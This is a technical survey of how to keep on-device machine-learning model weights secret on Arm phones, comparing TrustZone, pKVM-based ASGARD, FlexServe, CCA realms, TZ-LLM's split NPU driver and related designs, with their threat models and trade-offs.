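The comparison leaves out the overhead of passing messages between the two sides, which favours ShadowNet because ShadowNet passes more messages. However, it tests only one small network and uses a competing team's reconstruction of ShadowNet. The gap might narrow for a language model, whose wider layers would give the accelerator more work each time it receives data.

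In Zhou and colleagues' prototype of ArrowCloak, one block of BERT took 923 milliseconds, and the accelerator was computing for about 6 of them. They wrote the prototype in Python and connected the protected and unprotected sides through sockets, so a polished version would be much faster, but the accelerator would still have to wait for the protected side.

### When each choice makes sense

Protecting the whole model is the better choice wherever the protected side can use the accelerator and get enough memory. It needs no retraining, and its security doesn't depend on which related models are public. But it requires changes to the hypervisor or the secure world's software, which usually have to come from the phone's manufacturer rather than an app developer. A model small enough to run acceptably on the main processor can run entirely inside the protected side without these changes.

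TEESlice suits a device whose protected side cannot use the accelerator, if the company can retrain the model and its private contribution is a small addition to a public model. Many fine-tuned language models fit that description. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining TEESlice with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but the largest model they tested was BART, an older and much smaller language model.

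A company that can't retrain its model or bring the accelerator into the trusted environment could use Amulet, if its users will tolerate waiting three to five times as long. Disguises based on scaling, permutation and simple masks are hard to recommend for any model fine-tuned from a public one. They would stop someone who copies the weights from memory, but not someone who knows the published attacks on them.

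## Choosing between the secure world, a protected virtual machine and a realm

Arm's designs offer three isolated environments that could hide a whole model: TrustZone's secure world, a protected virtual machine and a realm. They differ most in who may install software in them and whether the manufacturer's NPU software will run there. For a company that builds models but not phones, these two differences will usually determine the choice.

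### The secure world

The phone's manufacturer chooses the operating system that runs in the secure world, such as Google's Trusty or the open-source OP-TEE. These systems are tiny and host a few trusted applications, for jobs such as recognising the owner's face and enforcing copyright on films. Moon and colleagues report sizes of 1.5 MB on Google's Pixel XL and 0.21 MB on Samsung's Galaxy S7.

*CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the secure world as usually reserved for the vendor's own services, with no way for outside developers to run their code there. Manufacturers have good reason to keep others out, since a flaw in the secure world may expose everything else on the phone. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) says vendors responded to a history of serious attacks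 on TrustZone systems by restricting what the secure world can do, including its memory and its access to graphics processors.

Because the secure world's operating system is small, it also can't run ordinary NPU drivers. An NPU's software has two parts. The kernel driver calls Linux functions to do things like allocate memory and set clock speeds. A library that runs alongside the app sends the model's work to the kernel driver, and manufacturers often release this library only as compiled code. On the Rockchip chip that Moon and colleagues used, the library depends on standard Linux libraries for C and C++. A secure operating system doesn't provide the same kernel functions or run programs compiled for Linux. The chip's manufacturer could port both parts, but a model developer without the source code could not.

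Moon and colleagues discuss two earlier workarounds. GPUReplay puts a minimal driver in the secure world that only replays jobs its developers recorded beforehand, so it can't run an unfamiliar model. StrongBox lets both worlds share a graphics processor but requires substantial changes to the secure monitor. TZ-LLM instead moves only the driver's data plane into the secure world.

### Protected virtual machines and page ownership

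A protected virtual machine runs in the normal world with its own kernel and programs. A hypervisor hides them from the phone's main operating system, called the host. Android's reference hypervisor is pKVM (protected kernel-based virtual machine), which Google built by extending KVM, the virtualization software in Linux.

Most of KVM remains in the host kernel, where it creates virtual machines, schedules them and allocates their memory. Only a small part, about 12,000 lines by Moon and colleagues' count, runs at EL2 and enforces the isolation. According to the Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture*, the bootloader starts the Linux kernel at EL2, and the kernel then drops to EL1, leaving the hypervisor at EL2. From then on, the threat model includes a hostile kernel.

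Ordinary KVM switches the stage-2 page table off while the host is running, which lets the host read every virtual machine's memory. pKVM keeps the table on and also uses it to record who owns each page. A page that holds part of a model goes through these stages:

1. When the phone starts, the host owns all memory except the hypervisor's own.
2. To start a virtual machine, the host donates pages to it. The hypervisor removes those pages from the host's stage-2 table.
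3. The virtual machine can share a few pages back with the host, for example to receive prompts and return answers. Sharing or lending a page gives someone else temporary access but doesn't change its owner.
4. When the virtual machine stops, or the host reclaims a page early, the hypervisor wipes the page before the host gets it back.

The host still schedules the virtual machine's processor time as it would an app's, and Android can kill the virtual machine when memory runs short. If the host tries to read a donated page, however, the hypervisor raises an exception that crashes either the offending program or the host kernel.

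pKVM also requires an IOMMU in front of every device capable of DMA, and it has to watch the secure world. A hostile host could ask a secure-world service to copy a buffer and give it an address inside the virtual machine. The service generally has no way to know that the host has lost access to that address, and might obey. pKVM therefore intercepts every *smc* call from the host and checks requests to share memory. The defence still depends on correct software in the secure world, which remains part of the trusted computing base.

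### How ASGARD adds the NPU

pKVM as Moon and colleagues found it assigned every device to the host. ASGARD extends it so that a protected virtual machine can operate the NPU directly, an arrangement known as passthrough. The extension maintains three invariants, conditions that must hold at all times.

*Complete mediation* means the hypervisor alone controls every interface that affects isolation. These interfaces include the stage-2 tables, the registers and page tables of every IOMMU, and the control that resets the NPU. The hypervisor takes control of them during secure boot, before an attacker can run anything, and reads their addresses from a hardware description that the bootloader has verified. The host can reclaim pages from a virtual machine but never from the hypervisor.

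*Exclusive assignment* means that at most one virtual machine has the NPU at a time. Only that machine can reach the NPU's registers, and only the NPU's IOMMU contains entries for that machine's memory. If two parties could command the NPU at once, one could make it copy the other's weights.

*No residual state* means that nothing from one user remains in the NPU when the next user gets it. Registers and on-chip memory may still contain pieces of a model after a job ends, so the hypervisor resets the NPU between users.

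The virtual machine runs Linux, so Rockchip's kernel driver and closed library work there unmodified. Moon and colleagues added roughly 2,200 lines to the hypervisor, nearly all for the IOMMU, and didn't change the secure monitor.

The guest adds the most code that must be trusted. After switching off 471 of the 915 settings in an already compact Android kernel and removing unused programs, Moon and colleagues still had an image of 17.4 MB, more than eleven times the size of the Pixel XL's secure operating system. A flaw anywhere in that image could expose the model but would not give access to the rest of the phone, because the guest has no special access to ordinary memory. A manufacturer therefore risks less by allowing outside code in a protected virtual machine than in the secure world. ASGARD takes advantage of this by having the model's provider sign the guest image.

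Moving ASGARD to another chip takes considerable work. Moon and colleagues examined Google's Pixel 6, whose accelerator has its own IOMMU driver. A port would have to split that driver between the host and the hypervisor. Only Trusty, in the secure world, can reset the accelerator, so the hypervisor would need extra code to send it each reset request, and every reset would take longer.

### FlexServe's mixture of the two

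FlexServe combines the secure world with a hypervisor. Wu and colleagues wrote the inference program as a trusted application of about 8,300 lines. Its code and variables are in TrustZone's secure memory, while the weights and KV cache are in normal memory that the hypervisor hides from the operating system. The design doesn't need a second Linux kernel.

The device's manufacturer has to sign the inference program. One program can serve several companies' models, so a developer might only have to supply encrypted weights. But the program currently supports only the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and developers with other kinds of models would have to wait for a new signed version.

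Wu and colleagues don't use a protected virtual machine because it needs extra memory for its own kernel and software, and because virtualization slows the phone even when no model is running.

The memory argument looks weak for large models, because a stripped-down Linux system adds little to 8 GB of weights. ASGARD's complete guest image takes 17 MB. A running kernel needs more memory than its image, but Moon and colleagues gave each virtual machine only 512 MB in total, including the model.

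With FlexServe's own hypervisor protection switched on, Wu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.46% on a standard set of processor tests. FlexServe avoids this slowdown when idle by turning off the stage-2 table after a period without requests. Before the table is turned off, a component at EL3 records a hash of the hypervisor's code and data. It checks the hash when the next request arrives, in case the kernel has altered the hypervisor in the meantime. Switching the protection back on takes about 3 milliseconds. No weights can remain in normal memory when the table is turned off, because nothing else hides them there. The benefit is small, and it disappears on a phone that already keeps pKVM running for other purposes. Switching the protection off and on this way also requires new code at EL3, which ASGARD avoids.

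Wu and colleagues make a better point when they say ASGARD doesn't address how to manage protected memory. ASGARD pins all of the guest's memory while the guest has access to the NPU. This hardly matters for the models Moon and colleagues tested, the largest of which needed about 55 MB, but it could be a serious problem for a language model that occupies half of a phone's memory.

ASGARD's strongest advantage over FlexServe is that it can use whatever library the manufacturer ships. FlexServe reuses the kernel half of Rockchip's driver but not the closed library, which runs a model as a black box and prevents FlexServe from using its own memory and scheduling techniques. Wu and colleagues instead relied on a community project that had reverse-engineered the NPU's matrix multiplication. Someone would probably have to repeat that work for each new family of NPUs. ASGARD avoids this, but Rockchip's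 library doesn't let developers choose the order of a model's operations, so Moon and colleagues had to cut their models into pieces beforehand to control the order.

On this evidence, ASGARD is the better fit for a manufacturer that wants to protect many kinds of small and medium-sized models with the NPU software it already has. FlexServe suits a large language model that must release memory when other apps need it. Nobody has yet shown an 8 GB model running in an ASGARD virtual machine, so the comparison for large models is partly a guess.

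### Realms and the granule protection check

ASGARD and FlexServe both need to trust the secure world. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) removes that need. It adds a realm world for protected virtual machines and a root world for the secure monitor.

CCA divides physical memory into blocks of 4 KB, called granules, and a granule protection table records which world each one belongs to. On every access, the hardware compares the granule's entry with the world the processor is currently in. This is the granule protection check, and it follows fixed rules:

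| Software running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The secure world and the realm world can't read each other's memory, so a flaw in a fingerprint service in the secure world would not expose a model in a realm. Because any granule of memory can change worlds while the phone is running, the protected side can grow to gigabytes without a contiguous region.

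The check separates worlds but not one realm from another. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), trusted firmware at EL2 in the realm world, separates the realms. The ordinary hypervisor still controls how much memory and processor time each realm gets, but it has to go through the RMM. To give a realm more memory, the hypervisor first transfers a granule to the realm world, after which the hardware stops the hypervisor from reading it. The hypervisor then calls the RMM to map the granule into a particular realm. The RMM adds the granule to that realm's page tables only after verifying that the transfer has taken place and that no other realm is using the granule.

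A realm runs an ordinary Linux system, much like a pKVM guest. CCA's designers also intended outside companies to supply a realm's contents. A realm can produce signed evidence of what it is running before its owner sends it a model.

In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2026) credit CCA with a smaller trusted computing base, which includes the RMM, at about 27,000 lines of code, but not a hypervisor of about 300,000. CCA doesn't have this advantage over pKVM, whose trusted part has only 12,000 lines. For a phone that already has pKVM, the main benefits of CCA would be independence from the secure world and encryption of realm memory.

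Under CCA, protected memory can belong to only one realm, so two realms that use the same large language model each need a full copy. CAEC changes the RMM to let realms share protected memory after they have verified each other. Sharing a language model between two realms this way cut the system's total memory use by 16.6% to 44.4%.

The more serious gap is realms' access to the accelerator. In their 2025 study of model protection, Abdollahi and colleagues list assigning devices to realms as a planned addition to CCA, and the AgenTEE paper still describes it as upcoming a year later. Researchers have built prototypes that attach graphics processors and other devices to realms. Moon and colleagues suggest that ASGARD's passthrough design could move into the RMM, but they didn't build this.

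### What the CCA evaluations measured

In the 2025 study, Abdollahi and colleagues made an early estimate of the overhead of using a realm. They had no CCA chip, so they used the Fixed Virtual Platform, Arm's software simulator. They ran eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to TinyLlama, a chat model of about 1.2 GB, first in an ordinary virtual machine and then in a realm. For each model and setting, they started five virtual machines and ran five inferences in each. The simulated main processor did all the arithmetic.

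Realms executed 17% to 22% more instructions. For TinyLlama, the count rose from about 82 billion to 97 billion. Abdollahi and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to interrupts, because each one that takes the processor out of a realm passes through the RMM before the hypervisor can handle it. Returning results to the ordinary side took up to 2.3 times as many instructions, but these were a tiny part of the total.

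The simulator counts instructions accurately but doesn't reproduce the timing of caches and memory, so these figures don't measure slowdowns. Abdollahi and colleagues warn against reading the results as predictions for real hardware.

They also tested how well hiding the weights protects against membership inference. The attacker's success rate fell by an average of 12.4 percentage points for AlexNet and 4.2 points for ResNet18. In three of the 18 tests the attack worked better without the weights, so the averages are rough. Any barrier that hides the weights and returns only labels should give a similar benefit.

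Abdollahi and colleagues timed AgenTEE, although not on a CCA chip either. AgenTEE protects an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, by putting the agent's code and the model in separate realms. They ran it on OpenCCA, a platform that Bertschi and Shinde (2025) built to run CCA software on a $250 Radxa Rock 5B board. OpenCCA uses stand-ins for the CCA instructions that the board lacks and provides none of CCA's security.

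Agents running in realms took up to about 5% longer to answer than as ordinary processes, and up to about 2.5% longer than in ordinary virtual machines. These overheads are much lower than the simulator's 17% to 22%, but the board has no hardware for granule protection checks, so the timings leave out any time those checks would add during inference. Answers were very slow even without realms. A chatbot using Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, took 290 seconds per query in realms and 278 seconds without them. A modern phone would be faster, but letting the realm use an accelerator would probably help far more than removing the remaining overhead.

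### What devices on sale in late 2026 allow

Android supports protected virtual machines through the Android Virtualization Framework (AVF). The Android Open Source Project's *Getting started with Android Virtualization Framework* lists the Pixel 6 and 7 phones, the Pixel Fold and the Pixel Tablet as development devices. The Pixel 6 comes with the framework turned off, and the instructions for turning it on include unlocking the bootloader. An owner who followed them would have to relock the bootloader before ASGARD's virtual machine would start.

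Manufacturers can use a hypervisor other than pKVM. Qualcomm, for example, has described adding its own, Gunyah, to the framework. A developer's guest image might work with either hypervisor, but the code that protects the NPU would need a separate version for each. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* defines a protected virtual machine as one that runs in either the normal world or the realm world, so software written for today's protected virtual machines may move to CCA fairly easily.

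Podroid, an independent app, already runs on the framework and lists the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 series among the phones where it can run a guest system at near-native speed. Android Authority reported that Google has developed a Terminal app that runs Debian Linux in a virtual machine. Neither is an example of a protected model with access to the NPU.

Android can give a virtual machine direct access to a device, but only if the phone's manufacturer has prepared for it. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Getting started with device assignment*, the manufacturer must describe each assignable device and its IOMMU in a special file, list the device in the phone's system files, and have the bootloader pass the description to Android and to the virtual machine's firmware. The host kernel must also support the feature. In Android 15, developers could test it from a command line, but apps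 had no programming interface for it. The guide doesn't cover later versions, so a later release may have added one. Even then, an app could use the NPU this way only on phones whose manufacturer had listed it.

Apple has put a time-shared protected accelerator into mass-market products. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a separate processor, with its own operating system and encrypted memory, that handles the device's most sensitive data. In the A11 to A13 chips, the Secure Enclave had its own neural engine. Since the A14 and M1, the Secure Neural Engine has been a secure mode of the main neural engine. A hardware controller switches the engine between ordinary and protected work and resets its state at each switch, as ASGARD's third invariant also requires. A separate encryption key and memory range limit what the engine can reach in secure mode.

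Apple uses this mode to turn images of a face or an eye into the mathematical form that Face ID and Optic ID need. The design shows that secure sharing of an accelerator is practical at scale. However, the Secure Enclave starts only an operating system with a valid signature for the device, and Apple gives outside developers no way to run their own models there.

The most recent account, the AgenTEE paper from April 2026, reported that no CCA hardware was commercially available. Arm announced the underlying processor extension in 2021, but Bertschi and Shinde found no public Arm processor with it in 2025. Such delays have happened before. Bertschi and Shinde note that ordinary development boards still lacked a hypervisor level for the secure world eight years after Arm announced it in 2017. A company shouldn't plan a product around realms until a manufacturer names a phone that has them.

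Researchers have avoided these restrictions by using development boards. ASGARD, FlexServe and OpenCCA all run on boards with chips from Rockchip's RK3588 family. Bertschi and Shinde chose the OpenCCA board partly because its owner can replace the firmware at EL3, which phone manufacturers normally lock. The prototypes show that the designs work on this hardware, but an outside developer could not install them on a customer's phone. For now, every way of protecting a phone's NPU requires the manufacturer's cooperation.

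| Situation | Choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer wants to protect many kinds of model with its existing NPU software | Protected virtual machine, as in ASGARD | A Linux guest to trust, and new hypervisor code for each chip |
| A manufacturer wants to protect a large language model and let other apps reclaim its memory | FlexServe's mixture | New code at EL2 and EL3, and custom NPU routines |
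| A manufacturer doesn't want to run a hypervisor | Secure world alone, as in TZ-LLM | Memory must be contiguous, and the inference program runs in a highly privileged world |
| An outside developer has a model that runs well enough on the main processor | Protected virtual machine without the NPU | Works only on phones that support it and let the app use it |
| An outside developer needs the NPU on Android | An agreement with the manufacturer, or a server | No general way for apps to attach a protected NPU |
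| An outside developer needs a protected accelerator on an iPhone | A server | Apple reserves the Secure Neural Engine for its own functions |
| A company can wait several years, or won't trust the secure world | Realm, with a protected virtual machine as the starting point | No CCA hardware on sale as of April 2026, and NPU support still to come |

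## Dividing the accelerator driver between the two sides

Running a secret model on the NPU requires a driver, and the phone's only complete one is part of the untrusted operating system. Copying it to the protected side would also bring in the Linux subsystems it relies on for devices, memory, interrupts and power management. These subsystems are part of the 60,000 lines of code that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid, and a mistake in any of them could expose the model's weights.

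Keeping a complete driver on each side would also be slow. Each driver keeps its own record of the NPU's state, so every handover means detaching the NPU from one driver and reinitialising it under the other. This took 32 milliseconds on Wang and colleagues' board. A language model runs many matrix multiplications for every token, and if ordinary apps could use the NPU between them, a single token might need dozens of handovers.

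TZ-LLM avoids both problems with what Wang and colleagues call a co-driver. The full driver stays where it is, and the 1,000-line data-plane driver in the secure world works alongside it.

### What can stay outside

The untrusted operating system can keep any driver function that does not touch a secret job's memory, the NPU's registers or the NPU's interrupts while the job is running.

Job scheduling passes this test because it only requires knowing that a job is waiting. Power management passes too, because the driver does it before and after a job. Writing the NPU's page table fails the test because the table determines which memory the NPU reads and writes. Handling the completion interrupt also fails, because an operating system that controlled it could report a job as finished before it was, and the model would continue with incomplete results.

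The words "while the job is running" mean that the operating system can configure the NPU when the phone starts and use it for ordinary apps between secret jobs. This is safe only if nothing left over from that earlier use can change what a secret job does. Wang and colleagues found that launching a job on the Rockchip NPU doesn't depend on the state of the full driver, because each job comes with its own page table, commands and buffers. Anyone dividing another NPU's driver would have to check this again. Wang and colleagues read an open-source Linux driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that they could extract a small data plane from it too, but they have built only the Rockchip version.

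The rule can miss indirect effects. An operating system that sets the clock speed might try to cause arithmetic errors by running the NPU outside its safe range. Wang and colleagues don't include clock control among the four openings for attack they analyse. The errors would probably spoil the model's answers rather than reveal its weights, but a cautious manufacturer could have trusted firmware refuse unsafe settings.

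### One secret job from start to finish

Suppose a language model in the secure world has reached a matrix multiplication in its tenth layer. TZ-LLM runs it as follows:

1. The protected driver prepares the job in secure memory. It fills in the NPU's page table, writes the register commands that describe the multiplication, and sets up the input and output buffers.
2. It gives the job the next sequence number, say 412.
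3. It sends the ordinary driver a shadow job, an empty queue entry that stands for job 412 but contains none of its addresses, commands or data.
4. The ordinary driver puts the shadow job in the same queue as jobs from ordinary apps. If a photo app is using the NPU, the shadow job waits.
5. When the shadow job's turn comes, the ordinary driver launches nothing itself. It makes an *smc* call that hands the NPU to the protected driver.
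6. The protected driver takes control of the NPU's registers, interrupts and memory access, and checks that job 412 is the right one to run.
7. It writes the location of the job's commands to the NPU's registers and starts the job.
8. When the NPU finishes, its interrupt goes directly to the secure world. The protected driver returns the NPU to ordinary use and reports that the shadow job is complete.
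9. The ordinary driver discards the shadow job and schedules the next one in the queue.

The ordinary driver already had separate functions for adding a job to the queue, launching it and handling its completion. TZ-LLM keeps that structure and replaces the function calls between the scheduler and the launcher with *smc* calls. The ordinary driver therefore needed only 167 new lines of code. It can still balance the model's jobs against those of other apps, because all jobs wait in one queue.

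Wang and colleagues also limit the damage that a bug in the new driver could do. The driver runs as an unprivileged program in the secure world, and the secure operating system lets it access the NPU's registers but no other secure device. The NPU can reach only the memory regions that hold the model's weights, intermediate results, page tables and commands. An attacker who took over the driver might get the model, but not the fingerprint data stored in the same secure world.

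### What the job checks stop

A hostile kernel can make the call in step 5 at any time and for any job. The protected driver therefore keeps its own record of jobs and launches a job only if it has been initialised but not yet issued and its sequence number is the next one due.

In a false launch, the kernel requests a job that the model never prepared or has only partly prepared. Without a check, the NPU might execute commands that an earlier job left in memory. The protected driver rejects the request because it has no record of an initialised job.

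A replay is a second request for job 411 after it has already run. By then the model may have reused the job's output buffer, so running the job again could overwrite newer results. The protected driver rejects the request because it has already issued job 411.

The kernel could also schedule jobs in the wrong order. Suppose jobs 412 and 413 are both ready, and 413 needs the output of 412. If the kernel schedules 413 first, the job passes the first check because the driver has initialised it but not yet issued it. The protected driver then checks the sequence number and blocks the job because it expects 412. Without this second check, job 413 would compute with whatever data was already in the buffer.

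TZ-LLM doesn't promise that the model will always work, but it checks jobs because tampering could do more than give the user wrong results. It might also help an attacker steal the model. Someone who could repeat or reorder layers at will could question many damaged versions of the same model, and comparing their answers might reveal more about individual layers than the intact model's answers would. Wang and colleagues argue that this risk justifies the checks, but they don't demonstrate such a theft or test the checks against an attacker.

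The kernel can also drop shadow job 412, but then job 413 never becomes the next one due and the model stops. The kernel can't fake the completion of job 412, because the completion interrupt doesn't pass through the kernel. It can therefore only delay the model, which it could already do by switching off the phone.

### Shadow threads for the processor

Some of a language model's work, such as attention and normalisation, runs on the main processor even when an NPU is available, and it runs faster when split across several cores. But secure operating systems traditionally give each trusted application only one thread, so it can use only one core at a time. Supporting more threads would normally require a more complicated scheduler in the secure world.

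TZ-LLM uses Linux's scheduler instead. An ordinary app has a shadow thread for each of the model's threads. When Linux schedules a shadow thread on a core, the shadow thread makes an *smc* call that starts or resumes the real thread on that core. Linux decides when each thread runs and for how long, but the secure operating system stores the threads' register contents, so Linux can't read them or change where a thread resumes.

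Linux could still run the threads in a harmful order. For instance, if two threads each compute half of a layer and a third combines the halves, a hostile scheduler could wake the third thread early. The secure operating system manages the locks that make threads wait for one another, so the third thread still cannot continue until both halves are done.

### Outsourcing work and verifying the result

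Wang and colleagues took the idea behind both mechanisms from earlier work on USB devices. In *Dancing with Giants*, Zhou, Yu and Gligor (2014) start from the view that people can trust a security-critical program only if it is small enough to verify formally. They call such programs wimps and ordinary operating systems giants. A wimp is too small to contain a file system or a full set of drivers, so it has to use the giant's and efficiently verify the results before relying on them. In their case study, a "wimpy kernel" ran isolated USB devices with over 99% of the usual USB code removed.

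The same three researchers describe the method in more detail in a patent, *Method and apparatus for on-demand isolated I/O channels for secure applications* (Gligor, Zhou and Yu, 2019). The untrusted operating system sets up a device and hands it over to the small trusted kernel, which verifies the configuration, assigns the device to a secure application, and later returns it to the operating system. They put device initialisation and configuration at about 51% of driver code on average, and power management at another 7.4%, so outsourcing these two jobs alone removes more than half of a typical driver.

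Outsourcing is worthwhile only when verifying a result is much simpler than producing it. Choosing the best time for a job requires knowing every app's demands on the NPU, but TZ-LLM can check the choice by looking at a record and comparing two numbers.

USB is a harder case because software assigns each device's address, and a hostile operating system can give two devices the same one. When the trusted kernel queries that address to identify the device, the genuine device may respond first and hide the other. The hidden device can later respond faster to a different kind of transfer and intercept or forge the user's data. The operating system can also suspend the hidden device during the check and let an outside signal, such as a network packet, wake it afterwards. Gligor and colleagues therefore have to verify that only the hubs leading to the chosen device are awake, and watch those hubs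 for wake-up signals.

A phone's NPU avoids these problems because it is part of the chip and its registers have fixed addresses. The driver does not reach the NPU through a bus of removable devices, so the protected side has far fewer claims to verify.

All of these designs keep the settings that enforce isolation out of the operating system's control. In the patent, the most privileged software controls which programs can access which memory and which devices can access it by DMA. TZ-LLM keeps the TrustZone controllers for memory, registers and interrupts in the secure world. Verifying these settings once wouldn't be enough if the operating system could still change them, because the kernel could briefly open the model's memory and copy the weights before the next check.

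In *Glider*, Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach (2014) split graphics drivers in much the same way. They observed that ordinary drivers both manage a device's resources and isolate its users from each other. They moved the management into an untrusted library inside each app and left the isolation in a small kernel module. They wanted to protect the kernel from apps that attack its large graphics driver, whereas TZ-LLM protects a program from the kernel. A similar split serves both purposes, which suggests that it reflects how accelerator drivers work and not just one team's threat model.

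In *µUSB*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) object to dividing a driver. They argue that any reliance on the ordinary operating system exposes the protected side to Iago attacks, and that finding the right boundary requires a laborious audit of the driver's functions and data structures. For USB, they say, the boundary would run through a few thousand kernel functions.

Their objection is much stronger for USB than for the Rockchip NPU. USB data often passes unencrypted through structures that the whole driver uses, while the ordinary half of TZ-LLM's driver never handles the model's data, and only a few kinds of call cross between the halves. But the objection would apply to an NPU whose driver mixes scheduling with preparing each job's memory, and TZ-LLM's approach might lose most of its appeal there.

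### Other places to put the driver

Designers have tried several other arrangements. For example, *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) protects models on an accelerator card in a data centre without trusting any software on the host computer.

| Design | Where the driver for secret jobs runs | What enforces secrecy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Small driver in the secure world, full driver outside | TrustZone settings and job checks | Engineers must divide each NPU's driver |
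| StrongBox | Ordinary operating system | Secure monitor | More code at the highest privilege level |
| GPUReplay | Small replayer in the secure world | TrustZone settings | Runs only jobs recorded in advance |
| FlexServe | Ordinary driver, moved into a sandbox | Hypervisor | A hostile kernel can alter the driver first |
| ASGARD | Full driver in a protected virtual machine | Hypervisor | A whole Linux guest to trust |
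| ASCEND-CC | Untrusted host computer | The NPU's own firmware | Needs an NPU with its own processor and memory |

StrongBox uses a single graphics driver in the ordinary operating system for both secret and ordinary jobs. The secure monitor at EL3 protects the secret ones, so nobody has to write a second driver. However, the most privileged software on the phone now has to deal with graphics jobs. Dhar and colleagues criticise designs of this kind for giving such software critical decisions about memory and access. A flaw in the monitor could expose everything on the phone, whereas a flaw in TZ-LLM's unprivileged driver could expose one model. Wang and colleagues add that StrongBox leaves the program that runs the model in the ordinary world, where a hostile kernel can alter it.

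GPUReplay, by Heejin Park and Felix Xiaozhu Lin, records how an ordinary driver communicates with the graphics processor, and the protected side repeats those steps with new input. This works well for a neural network that performs the same operations on every photograph, but less well for a language model, because prompts vary in length and the KV cache grows with every token. Developers would probably need many recordings, or one that adapts to different sizes.

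µUSB shows how such a recording might adapt. Zhang and colleagues record a USB driver in a virtual machine several times with slightly different inputs. They compare the recordings to find the values that change, such as memory addresses, and replace those values with variables. The results are templates, which range from about 1,000 events to more than 400,000, and the secure world can fill them in at run time. The method relies on USB devices following the same path each time they perform a given function. Nobody has shown that it works for a language model on an NPU, though the order of the model's layers is just as predictable.

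ASGARD runs the complete driver in the protected virtual machine, so the host operating system never sees individual jobs and doesn't need shadow jobs. Power and clock control may remain partly outside the virtual machine, because many phone chips use shared controllers that set power and clocks for several devices at once. A guest that has only the NPU would normally still depend on the host for both.

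The host also loses fine control over sharing the accelerator, because it can't run a photo app's job between two of the model's jobs unless the guest first releases it. In TZ-LLM, the shared queue makes this kind of switching between jobs routine.

### Could a hostile kernel alter FlexServe's driver?

FlexServe has one NPU driver and moves it between the kernel and a sandbox. The driver runs in the kernel while ordinary apps use the NPU. When the model needs the NPU, the hypervisor maps the driver's code and data and the NPU's registers into the sandbox's separate stage-2 page table and removes them from the kernel's table. The secure world then calls the driver inside the sandbox to launch its jobs. This design avoids the need to write a second driver and prevents the kernel from tampering with the driver during secret work.

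The untrusted operating system can tamper with the driver before the hypervisor protects it. Suppose an attacker takes over the kernel well after start-up and changes the driver's launch routine while it is in ordinary kernel memory. When the user later sends the model a request, the hypervisor moves the altered driver into the sandbox and shields it from further changes.

Wu and colleagues say that the driver's leftover state can't affect secret jobs, because launching a job is stateless. This is reasonable if the state is merely out of date, but it doesn't address altered instructions, or an altered pointer that makes the driver run the wrong routine. FlexServe checks a hash when it switches its protection back on, but that hash covers only the hypervisor, and Wu and colleagues describe no similar check of the driver.

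The attacker still couldn't easily copy the weights. Wu and colleagues describe a sandbox that contains the driver and the NPU's registers but not the model, so the altered driver can't simply read the weights with the main processor. It could instruct the NPU to copy them, but the IOMMU limits the NPU to pages that the hypervisor hides from the kernel. The NPU could move the weights from one hidden page to another, but the attacker still couldn't read them. These limits work even if the entire driver is malicious, provided that the sandbox doesn't give it control of the IOMMU.

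Wrong answers are a more serious problem. An altered driver that controlled the NPU's registers could probably start the wrong job or give the right one the wrong addresses. Either would break FlexServe's guarantee that each answer comes from the user's actual request and the actual weights. The signed record with each answer wouldn't reveal the fault, because FlexServe would sign a corrupted response like any other.

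Corrupted answers could also leak information. In principle, the driver could make the NPU place weights where the model's final scores belong, so that they influence which token the model chooses. The hypervisor's memory limits would not stop this, but the leak would be slow. Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so one token can convey at most about 17 bits. Eight gigabytes of weights is 64 billion bits. At ten tokens a second, a phone would need about 12 years to release them all, even if the attacker could use all 17 bits of every token. A hundred phones with the same weights could release them in about six weeks. A real attack would probably take longer, because it would get far fewer bits from each token.

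The model could also leak through the driver's own memory. An altered driver could save whatever it read from the NPU's registers in its pages, which the hypervisor returns to the kernel after the secret work. How much of the model this would reveal depends on the NPU.

FlexServe could fix much of this by recording a hash of the driver's code at start-up, when it assumes the kernel is trustworthy, and checking the code against that hash at every switch. The driver's data would be harder to check because it changes in normal use. Instead, the hypervisor could give the sandbox a fresh copy of the data containing only what the driver needs to launch a job. TZ-LLM avoids the problem by keeping its small driver in the secure world, where the kernel cannot write to it.

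This attack follows from the published design, but nobody has reported carrying it out. A company that cares only about keeping its weights secret could still reasonably choose FlexServe, but one that relies on correct answers should ask for the driver check first.

### When the NPU guards itself

ASCEND-CC doesn't need a trusted driver because the accelerator itself checks the tasks it runs. Dhar and colleagues built it by modifying the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre NPU. The ordinary driver on the host computer still copies the model to the card and queues the tasks, but it handles only encrypted weights, programs and data.

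Each task in the queue contains the starting address of a small program, such as one that multiplies matrices. A hostile host could add a task that copies out the weights, reorder the tasks, or change an address so that a task runs the wrong program. To prevent this, the model's owner uses a secret key to compute an authentication code over the programs in their proper order. This code is a short tag that nobody without the key can forge. The user who supplies the data learns the programs' addresses from the host and computes two more tags, one over those addresses and one over the owner's tag.

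When the host tells the card to run the model, the firmware first removes the host's access to the card's memory, including the task queue. It then recomputes the tags from the tasks and programs in that memory. It decrypts the weights and starts the model only if the tags match. After the run, it encrypts the answer before letting the host read it. The firmware also refuses debugging commands, which would otherwise let the host inspect the card's memory.

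TZ-LLM checks each job when its turn comes because the kernel keeps scheduling jobs while the model runs. ASCEND-CC checks the whole job list once and then locks it, so the host cannot reorder it afterward. In Dhar and colleagues' tests, this protection added only 0.028% to the running time of a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights.

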